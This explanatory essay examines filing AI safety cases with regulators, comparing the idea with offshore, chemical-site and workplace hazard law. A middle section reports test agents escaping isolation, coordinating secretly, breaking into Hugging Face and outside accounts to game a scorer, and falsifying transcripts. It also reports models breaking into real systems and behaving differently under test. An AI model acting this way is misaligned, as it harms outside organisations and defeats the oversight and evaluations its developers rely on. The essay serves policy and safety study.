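# Filing safety cases with a regulator before frontier AI models are deployed

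## What a safety case is and what it means to file one

A safety case is a document that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways have long had to write them, and since 2024 researchers have proposed a similar duty for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Before deploying a new model to customers or its own staff, a company would assess the model's hazards itself, argue in writing that it has them under control, and submit the document to a public authority. Versions of the proposal differ in how much power they give the authority, from only reading the document for information to barring anyone from using the model without the authority's approval.

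*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier models as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. A handful of companies develop them, and laws identify those companies by size. California's law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and it puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as summarised in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The severe harms at issue include a model helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and humans losing control of a model.

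### Scope, objectives, argument, evidence

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: scope, objective, evidence and argument. Suppose a teacher wants to take thirty pupils swimming in a lake, and the head will not sign the form until she has made her case in writing. The scope is the conditions under which she vouches for the trip, here a roped-off bay on a calm June afternoon with two lifeguards on duty. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as no more dangerous than the weekly lesson at the town pool. The evidence is the pupils' swimming certificates, a depth chart and a lifeguard's timed swim to the far rope. The argument connects the evidence to the objective. Weak swimmers will stay where they can stand and a lifeguard can reach anyone else within half a minute, so she concludes that the lake is no more dangerous than the pool.

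Without the argument, the head must guess what the pile of papers proves. For Buhl and colleagues, the defining feature of a safety case is its argument that a certain outcome holds, which neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of good practice can replace. That argument applies only within a certain scope, so the teacher's case no longer covers the trip if the wind picks up or the class moves to another beach.

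Their sketch for an AI model has the same structure. The scope is an assistant open to anyone with a free online account, with a second AI system monitoring for misuse. The scope also allows for a year of improvement in the prompts and tools that people build around the model, and the developer has to write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance. The objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The sketch is offered as an illustration, without any claim that a case built this way would be sound even for near-term systems.

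The head's refusal to sign follows from how safety cases work. The system is treated as unsafe until the argument for its safety succeeds, so a developer gets no credit just because nobody has found a problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* applies this to testing. If a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) fails to break the safeguards, that counts as evidence only if the developer also argues that the team was capable and had good reason to try.

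This default can delay the deployment of a safe model, because its developer may be unable to argue convincingly that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues accept that this could happen in theory but find it hard to imagine in practice. They seem to dismiss it too quickly. By their own account, the methods for arguing that a highly capable model is safe are immature, so developers will sometimes fail to make a convincing case for a harmless model. Anyone who favours the default has to think that these delays do less harm than releasing a dangerous model.

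### Hazard, risk and what is left over

The vocabulary of "safe enough" comes largely from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. At the lake, the deep water beyond the rope is the hazard, and a child drifting under the rope is the hazardous event. The probability of harm depends on how many children swim near the rope, how often one gets past it, and whether a lifeguard can get there in time. The rope and the lifeguards are risk reduction measures, and residual risk is the risk that remains once they are in place.

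Even a safe system carries some risk. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they warn that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. The restriction to recognised hazards is awkward for AI models, because a safety case can address only the hazards its writer thought to look for.

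*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies these terms to AI, where researchers usually say "threat model" for something close to a hazardous event. Its example of residual risk is a model that picks up knowledge about weapons because its training text touches on relevant topics. The text is too vast for the developer to remove the problem completely. The developer then trains the model on human ratings of its answers, which discourages harmful ones imperfectly, and trains it further to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some harmful answers may still get through. Whoever is responsible for the remaining risk, called the "risk owner" in safety engineering, must decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

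The same researchers cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The remaining rate could supply at most half of an estimate of residual risk, because it does not measure how much damage one instance would do.

### Documents that look like a safety case

AI companies already write a good deal about safety, and much of it superficially resembles a safety case. Suppose a developer wants to sell a hypothetical model, Heron, as a general assistant through an online interface. Heron is good enough at biology that the developer worries it could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus.

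The developer will probably have a safety framework, which is a policy for the whole company. OpenAI (2026), for example, published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the new rules in California and the European Union. The framework of Heron's developer might require certain safeguards before the release of any model able to give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. It would not mention Heron, since it applies to every model alike. Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case must both show that the model meets the policy and justify the policy itself. The developer must explain why the threshold is set where it is and why a model that satisfies the policy is safe enough to release in the way planned.

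An evaluation report contains results, which might show that Heron answered 60 per cent of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions on which practising virologists scored 40 per cent. Those results don't establish whether the questions test what an amateur would need to do harm, or whether the testers elicited the model's best performance.

The system card, which the developer publishes with the model, reports such results and describes the safeguards. It is the closest thing to a safety case. Buhl and colleagues think that existing system cards arguably already contain a safety argument, which is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. But the argument is implicit. A reader who learns that Heron's filter stopped 97 per cent of test attacks has to work out whether that makes the model safe enough, and cannot know whether the developer would reason the same way.

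For a certificate of compliance with fixed rules, the regulator decides in advance which tests a developer must run and which kind of filter it must install, and an inspector confirms that Heron's developer did both. Heron could still be dangerous, even with an accurate certificate, if the people who wrote the rules had not foreseen what it turned out to be good at. However, outsiders can read fixed rules and inspectors can apply them consistently, whereas the review of a safety case depends on the reviewer's judgement, so an inadequate case may pass. Buhl and colleagues accept this and suggest combining the two approaches, with fixed rules for the dangers that regulators understand well.

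Heron's safety case would draw on all this material. The developer might claim that, if Heron is sold through this interface with this filter running, it will not raise the chance of a mass-casualty attack above a stated level over the next twelve months. The case would then list the routes to such an attack that the developer considered, and explain why the test questions cover the difficult steps and why the 3 per cent of attacks on the filter that succeed would not together yield a usable recipe. Much of the point of writing these reasons down is to let outsiders dispute them.

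### Assessing, filing and acceptance

When the developer finishes Heron's safety case, it has made an assessment. It then files the case by submitting it to a public authority. The authority accepts the case by formally deciding that it is adequate, and deployment may not begin until it does.

OpenAI's plans in the autumn of 2026 relied on extensive assessment without outside acceptance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Several senior managers would review the documentation, and each could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from isolated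 research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside customers. A review with a veto looks much like acceptance, except that the reviewers work for the company whose model is under review.

A developer can also file a safety case without the regulator having to accept it. Buhl and colleagues describe a duty to submit safety cases to a regulator that has no power to penalise developers or restrict deployment. They see this as a sensible interim measure because the regulator would gain practice in reading safety cases, and lawmakers could add powers later if evidence of serious risk appeared. California already has a similar arrangement for a narrower kind of document. Large developers send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default, according to National Law Review.

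Several plans from 2026 would give an outside body more say, though not all of them would have it accept a safety case. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to which developers would at first voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, a model would later have to pass the body's assessment before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The developer would submit the model itself for testing, so a pass would be more like a certificate than the acceptance of an argument.

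Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model found to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. With only a power to block, someone has to establish the danger to stop a model, and the model can be released if the authority does nothing. If the law instead required the authority to accept its safety case first, inaction would keep the model off the market.

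Other proposals leave open whether assessment alone would be enough or a company would need an authority's consent. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. But the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that their text does not settle who would enforce this or what part governments would play.

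### How the idea reached AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers show their systems are safe by using the safety case, which it borrows from British industry. People were already asking developers for proof of safety, but no one had worked out in detail what that proof should look like. A California bill, for example, called for a "positive safety determination" but left its content vague. Under the proposal, the developer would write the safety case and an evaluator, perhaps a regulator or an industry committee, would assess it. The central claim would be that the probability of a catastrophe over a fixed period of deployment is below some limit, such as 0.1 per cent. To extend that period, the developer would need a new assessment. The paper also sorts the possible arguments into four families, the first of which is that the model is incapable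 of causing a catastrophe.

Later that year, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI examined how companies and regulators would use safety cases. They concluded that safety cases currently suit the industry better than fixed rules for judging deployments, because the technology changes fast, developers know more than regulators, and the few companies involved can bear the cost.

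The UK AI Security Institute took on much of the drafting. It began with a definition from a Ministry of Defence standard and set out to write parts of safety cases that it hoped others could assemble later. The institute's *Safety Cases* lists work from December 2024 to June 2025, including a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, a sketch on controlling an untrusted model, and an example about safeguards against misuse.

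Meanwhile, developers were adding the idea to their own frameworks. The AI Security Institute noted early on that Anthropic had tentatively planned "affirmative cases" for more capable models, and that Google DeepMind had a mitigation level called "safety case with red team validation". In later wording, which appears in the comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic committed to identifying the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. OpenAI adopted the term later. It was calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September 2026, and by November it listed them among the processes it had introduced.

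*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) says that a safety case covering every risk over a frontier model's whole life did not seem feasible at the time. Almost two years later, OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

Feakins and colleagues, who write from the older tradition of safety engineering, think AI researchers borrowed the name and left much of the method behind. The argument that an aircraft is safe rests on careful engineering decisions throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of it. They say AI developers tend to make the safety case only after the model exists, and to base it on having found nothing wrong. If AI safety cases leave out the method, its use in other industries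 is no reason to adopt them. Buhl and colleagues also report that practitioners in those industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

The complaint applies more to Clymer and colleagues, who chose to focus on deployment decisions, than to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend that a developer start the case while designing the system and keep it up to date after release. OpenAI's September guidelines have the opposite gap, because they apply to reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They therefore don't cover the decision that a pre-deployment filing would be about.

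## How hazards in AI systems differ from localised workplace risks

Employers already have to assess hazards, and for many the job is simple because the hazards are localised, meaning that the harm stays in a known place and reaches only people the employer can identify in advance. One example is a fixed power press that stamps sheet steel in a workshop, with no guard to keep hands out from under the tool. The people at risk are the operators, the fitter who maintains the press and anyone who walks past. Everyone understands how the injury would happen, and presses have crushed enough hands for insurers and inspectors to estimate how often it happens on an unguarded machine.

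Those four features (a fixed place, an identifiable group, a known mechanism and a record of accidents) keep the assessment short. The employer lists the press as a hazard, fits a guard that stops the tool when a hand is inside, trains the operators, and has someone check every week that nobody has tied the guard open. If all this fails, one person may lose fingers, and a colleague can switch the press off within seconds. The employer has little reason to send the assessment to a public authority beforehand, because an inspector can judge it later by looking at the press.

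### Hazards that cross the fence

A refinery stands in one place, but an accident there can harm people outside it. Safety engineers call this a major-accident hazard, and several countries have separate filing rules for it. BP's refinery in Texas City had such an accident on 23 March 2005. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), workers restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without drawing any off, while faulty instruments hid the rising level. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and caught fire. The explosions killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers close to the stack, and injured 180. An emergency order required 43,000 people to stay indoors, and the blast damaged houses three-quarters of a mile away.

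The refinery had looked safe because its injury rate, the measure BP watched most closely, was very low. After the accident, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine safety at its five American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, excess pressure, corrosion and other failures that can end in a fire or a toxic release. BP had become much better at personal safety and took the falling injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, but precautions against injury such as handrails and hard hats do not stop a level gauge from sticking.

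The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, also paid less attention to rare catastrophes because it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. AI developers could repeat BP's mistake if they judge safety by the number of rude or wrong answers per thousand conversations. That number may fall every month while the chance that the model helps with a serious attack rises.

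### Models under test that reached other companies

In July 2026, harm spread from an AI developer's testing to an outside company. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools, on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. It had left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure what the models could do without them. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around both restrictions and began to pool their work.

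*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board were from that group. The agents wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to beat.

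Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, bore most of the outside harm. The agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials for its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and calling in forensic specialists. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets users download. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 28 July that the agents had also used four accounts on four outside services without permission.

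An internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, played a smaller part, so the harm came mostly, but not entirely, before release. An internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what the agents were doing. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert.

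The outside evidence is good but narrow. Two of the investigators work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI, spent six days at its offices and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they report that they disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. They did not examine its earlier warnings, its own investigation or its planned repairs, so the public has to rely largely on OpenAI's account of those matters.

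OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. A misunderstanding with the test supplier had left the machines connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no connection. In the worst case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live business data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing. The organisations lost control of their data whatever the cause, which Anthropic considers, perhaps fairly, closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models'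 alignment.

### The argument for treating AI differently

People who want separate rules for AI models usually begin by arguing that the victims may be far from the developer's workplace. A workplace assessment of OpenAI's offices would not have listed Hugging Face among those at risk. If the hypothetical Heron helped someone grow a virus, the victims could live on another continent. Opponents can correctly reply that cars, medicines and pesticides also harm strangers far from the factory, and that product law has dealt with them for decades. But that does not make workplace law a suitable model for AI, and lawmakers must still decide whether to regulate AI models like medicines, refineries or something else.

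Every copy of a model also has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. A guard rusting through on one press doesn't make the press next door unsafe, but a trick that defeats Heron's safety training in one conversation will probably work in others. In the July attack, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main push quickly joined in, which suggests how alike copies can be. However, they were reading one another's messages, so persuasion may explain this as much as any shared flaw.

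A strong objection is that when a model runs on the developer's own computers, a shared flaw can be fixed for every customer at once. A car maker has to get every owner to a garage, whereas Heron's developer could correct the model centrally. Firms also put different filters around the same model, so some copies are less exposed than others. But the developer can begin this quick repair only after someone has found the flaw.

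Some people deliberately look for ways to misuse AI models, whereas workers using a press try to avoid injury. Heron's filter stopped 97 per cent of test attacks. If a machine guard failed at random 3 per cent of the time, the employer could estimate the injury rate by multiplying that figure by how often hands stray under the tool, but an attacker who fails can try again. If every attempt had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.97^*n*, or about 26 per cent for ten attempts and 95 per cent for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent. A trick that has failed once will often fail again, and the developer can close a suspicious account, but someone who finds a trick that works can also pass it on.

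Banks, airports and nuclear sites also face determined adversaries, and existing law regulates them adequately. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that nuclear operators stay liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and propose the same principle for AI companies. Adversaries therefore don't put AI beyond regulation. But they do make safety cases harder to apply to AI, because engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases separate, and Feakins and colleagues note practical difficulties in carrying the method from one field to the other.

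An assessment can go out of date even if the developer doesn't change the model. Customers connect the model to new tools, and people with access to the weights can fine-tune it (train it further), which may strengthen a dangerous skill or remove a safeguard. Industrial plants change too. At Texas City, the temporary trailers near the stack made an accident deadlier without any change to the tower. Refineries have a procedure called management of change, in which staff reconsider the hazards before they alter anything, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists problems in how BP applied it to the trailers. An AI developer could adopt the same procedure for its own changes but, unlike a refinery manager, may never learn what a customer has connected to the model.

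Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can get all the copies back. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research prototype, which would have achieved little if the weights had already been on the internet. This problem applies only to some models, and open weights can also help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. A developer should consider this benefit when deciding whether to publish weights, but also that it cannot reverse publication.

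Accident data for AI systems is also scarce. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such a list can't give an incident rate, because it doesn't include the total number of runs. In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But that rate describes a particular batch of tests with a particular wrong setting, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a model that customers are using. Counts also depend on whether anybody looks for incidents. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have gone on believing that it had no such incidents.

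Like AI developers, nuclear and chemical companies have few disasters to count, yet safety cases developed in those industries. AI developers even have an advantage, because they can run a model through a hundred thousand trials, while refinery operators cannot repeatedly cause explosions to study them. This is probably the best objection to treating AI as a special case, provided that the trials resemble conditions after deployment. Baker and colleagues warn that time without an accident is "not necessarily an indication that all is well".

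Trials may not resemble real use, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a factory press works the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A model can also mistake a real setting for a simulation, as Anthropic's incidents show. One model noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but later concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. At OpenAI, the agents tried to alter the record of the test. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, and wherever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than a human reader.

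An AI model may behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Car makers have sold diesel engines with software that recognised an emissions test, and regulators responded by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Testing under real conditions works only partly for AI models, because a regulator cannot let a model help with a real virus to see how far it would go.

### Six cases

These differences do not cleanly separate AI systems from other hazards. The table applies the four marks of a localised hazard to three older hazards and three AI systems.

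| Case | Fixed place? | Exposed people known in advance? | Mechanism understood? | Accident records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded press | Yes | Yes | Yes | Plenty |
| Chlorine tank | The tank is fixed, but gas drifts downwind | Roughly, from a map of the area | Yes | Many small leaks, few large ones |
| Pathogen laboratory | The building is fixed, but an infection can leave | Only the first people exposed | Largely | Few for serious escapes |
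| Warehouse robot | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Some |
| Model served online | No, though one company controls access | No | Poorly | Few |
| Model with open weights | No, and nobody controls the copies | No | Poorly | Few |

The warehouse robot is an AI system that poses a nearly ordinary workplace hazard. Its software may behave unexpectedly, and a bad update could affect a whole fleet, but the robot can only hit people near it. The employer can fence off its lanes, train the staff and fit a stop button, much as it can with the press.

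The amount of chlorine in a tank limits the harm a leak can do. An engineer who knows how many tonnes are inside and which way the wind blows can estimate how far a dangerous cloud would travel. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory has no such limit because it multiplies. A model with open weights is more like the pathogen than the chlorine, since people can keep copying it after its release. However, a laboratory usually knows which organisms it stores, whereas a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after others have started using it.

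The two language models differ mainly in how much control the company keeps. A company that serves a model online can monitor how people use it, change the filter or withdraw the model. It loses all three powers once it releases the weights. The same legal requirements would therefore be either too strict for the served model or too lenient for the open one.

### Local risks and the firms that use AI

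Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put many more AI systems in the same category as the warehouse robot. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which spreads gradually as organisations learn how to use it. On this view, a model's danger depends heavily on the setting, and the firms that use it and the regulators who already oversee their sectors should do much of the work of controlling it. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can see which patients it fails more easily than the model's developer can.

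They extend the argument to deliberate misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether a salesman or a fraudster will send it. They would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, secure software and staff training. They also regard catastrophic misalignment, in which a model causes disaster by pursuing aims its developers did not intend, as a speculative risk. They favour policies that make society more resilient over those that try to restrict who can have powerful models.

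Much AI regulation already fits this view. The EU's AI Act calls a system "high-risk" mainly because of its intended use, in areas such as hiring, education or policing. Kierans and colleagues contrast this with the Act's category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which depends on what a model can do before anyone has chosen a use for it. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, and the employer who uses it can check it for bias, but the model it runs on may fall into the systemic-risk category. Kierans and colleagues also accept Kapoor's criticism that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for AI because they are centrally controlled and physically constrained, and they limit their own comparison to civilian nuclear power stations.

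The July attack supports Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience, because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI had noticed what its agents were doing. But the harm came directly from the developer's testing, with no hospital or employer in between to take responsibility. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed its models getting in. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about most uses of AI, and a duty to file a safety case for every hiring tool would waste effort. The argument for filing is strongest for the few models that could cause harm without involving the firms that use them.

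### Consequences for a filing

A risk assessment for a factory press has to cover the people who work near it, who can see the machine and complain about it. A safety case for a frontier model has to cover people who have no dealings with the developer and may never have heard of the model. They cannot read the case or refuse the risk, so someone else must judge the case on their behalf. The developer cannot list them by name or address, so it has to identify them by how harm could reach them, for example as companies whose systems the model could break into.

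Deciding what a safety case should cover is harder for an AI system than for a machine. The model's weights alone are too little, since the filters and tools around them also affect the danger. The product that customers see may also be too little. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have caught what happened in testing, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) makes the same claim about OpenAI's products. If so, a sound case for the public product would not have covered the same model being tested with those safeguards off. A case about one agent also doesn't cover a thousand that can communicate. OpenAI concluded that a shared message board let its agents do much more than any of them could have done alone. A filing therefore has to specify the model, its safeguards, the people and tools it can reach, and how many copies will run together.

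The assessment of the press stays valid until somebody moves or modifies the machine. For a model served online, the developer can set an expiry date for the safety case and reopen it earlier if it adds a tool to the model or discovers a new ability. Feakins and colleagues expect engineers to maintain the case until they take the system out of service. Nobody can take a model out of service once its weights are public, even if its safety case turns out to be wrong, so that case would have to anticipate the tools and fine-tuning of later years.

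## How other hazardous industries file their own hazard assessments

Other industries whose hazards can reach people off site already have to assess them in writing, but laws differ on what happens to the document. A British offshore operator may not start until an authority accepts its safety case. The operator of a large British chemical site has to wait for the authority's conclusions. An American plant owner submits a plan that doesn't need approval, and under American workplace law the employer keeps its hazard analysis in its own files.

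### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988 the day shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental Petroleum, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and closed the open pipe with a metal plate. That evening the other pump stopped, and the night shift, who did not know the valve was missing, started the first one. Gas condensate, a light and very flammable liquid, most likely leaked past the plate and exploded. The crew had set the fire pumps to manual to avoid sucking in divers, and nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline, and this oil fed the fire until the gas pipelines burst. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom choked on smoke in the living quarters while they waited for instructions.

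Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire and made 106 recommendations in November 1990. Much of the old law specified what equipment operators had to carry. The Department of Energy enforced it while also promoting oil production, and one of its inspectors had visited the platform the month before the fire without noticing how badly the crew handled maintenance permits. Cullen wanted every operator to write a safety case, mainly so that the company would have to satisfy itself that its platform was safe. He also wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, to take over from the department and decide whether to accept each case.

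The current version of the law is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The operator of a production platform must file its safety case at least six months before the platform starts operating. The owner of an installation that doesn't produce oil or gas, such as a mobile drilling rig, must file three months before moving it into position. In both cases, the company must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely each accident is and how bad it would be, and chosen suitable measures against it. It must also show that its management can carry out those measures, including when contractors do the work.

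The authority learns of a new platform long before it receives the safety case. The operator sends in a design notification while it can still change the design, and must take account of any points the authority raises within three months. The operator must also engage an independent verifier before the design is complete. The verifier examines the parts whose failure could cause a major accident, which are defined to include computer programs, and the operator must record any reservations the verifier expresses.

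For oil and gas, HSE and the responsible government minister act together as the authority. They can ask for more information or changes before they accept a safety case. After acceptance, they can order the operator to revise it, but must give reasons and at least 28 days. If the revision is inadequate, they can suspend the case, and the platform must then shut down. The operator must follow the procedures in its case unless doing so would be unsafe and there is no time to revise the case. Running a platform without an accepted safety case, or departing from an accepted one, is a crime punishable by a fine or prison, according to the trade magazine Offshore.

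Operators must thoroughly review their safety cases at least every five years, and major changes take effect only once the authority accepts them. To drill another well, however, an operator only has to give 21 days' notice and may go ahead unless the authority objects. An AI regulator could similarly require acceptance of the main safety case for a model but only notice of smaller changes.

The offshore rules are also a less exact precedent because they define a major accident mostly by harm to people on the installation or working in connection with it, along with serious harm to the environment. An AI law would need a wider definition that covers harm to outsiders.

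### Chemical sites and their neighbours

The onshore rules give more weight to protecting the public. The *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) implement most of the EU's Seveso III Directive, according to HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*. The directive is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. COMAH places the heaviest duties on "upper tier" sites, which hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances.

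The operator of such a site writes a safety report, similar to a safety case. The report has to identify possible accident scenarios, show that the plant's design and maintenance are safe enough, and include an emergency plan. It must also give the authority enough information to decide what anyone may build nearby. For example, planners need to know whether a chlorine tank could release a dangerous cloud over the next field before they approve a school there.

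The report is due a reasonable time before construction, before operation, and before any modification that changes the stock of dangerous substances. The operator doesn't need to repeat information that is still valid. It must not begin any of these steps until the authority (HSE, usually with an environment agency) has sent its conclusions. Filing before construction helps because changing the design, for example by moving a tank, costs little at that stage.

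However, the authority does not formally accept the report. The COMAH regulations require it to send the operator its conclusions within a reasonable time or, if necessary, to prohibit operation. It must prohibit operation if the operator's precautions are "seriously deficient", and may do so if the operator has missed a filing deadline. The operator can appeal. On this wording, a site with a mediocre report could receive a list of criticisms and open anyway, whereas an offshore authority could withhold acceptance until the operator improved its case. But in both systems, the operator has to wait if the authority does nothing.

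COMAH operators review their safety reports every five years, or earlier if new facts justify it, including lessons from accidents and near misses at their own or other sites. A similar rule for AI would have required every developer to review its safety case after the attack on Hugging Face and check whether the same thing could happen at its own company.

### American plants that file, and analyses that stay on site

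In 1990, after a series of chemical disasters in the 1980s, the US Congress ordered two agencies to write rules on chemical accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which protects the public outside the plant, set up its Risk Management Program in 1996.

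Under the EPA programme, anyone who keeps more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance in a process must assess the danger and file a plan. The plan summarises the owner's precautions and emergency arrangements, lists serious accidents from the past five years, and describes what could happen if the substance escaped. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) reports 11,510 registered facilities for 2023, in industries from oil refining to food manufacturing.

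The owner has to analyse a worst-case release and an alternative scenario. For the worst case, the owner of a cold store that uses ammonia would assume that the largest vessel or pipe emptied in still weather, and calculate how far away the gas would be dangerous. The calculation can include the effect of a wall around the tank if the wall would survive the accident, but not that of a water spray that a person or device has to turn on. The alternative scenario must be more likely than the worst case and still reach beyond the fence, unless no such scenario exists, according to EPA's *What criteria should be used when selecting an alternative release scenario?*. In this scenario, the owner may assume that the spray works.

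A developer could do the same exercise for the hypothetical Heron. The worst case would describe what the model could do with its filter off, and the alternative would describe what might get past a working filter. A reader could then see how much the product's safety depended on the filter. An equivalent of the largest tank would be hard to find, because nobody knows the most harm a model could do.

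EPA sets stricter duties for more dangerous processes. A process belongs in the least strict category if no release in the past five years has had consequences outside the site and the worst case would not reach any homes, schools or hospitals. The strictest category includes many refineries and chemical works. The owner files a plan with EPA by the time the dangerous quantity is on site and updates it at least every five years. EPA doesn't approve the plan, so the owner doesn't wait for a reply. If EPA later finds that the precautions are failing, it can ask a court to order the owner to fix them.

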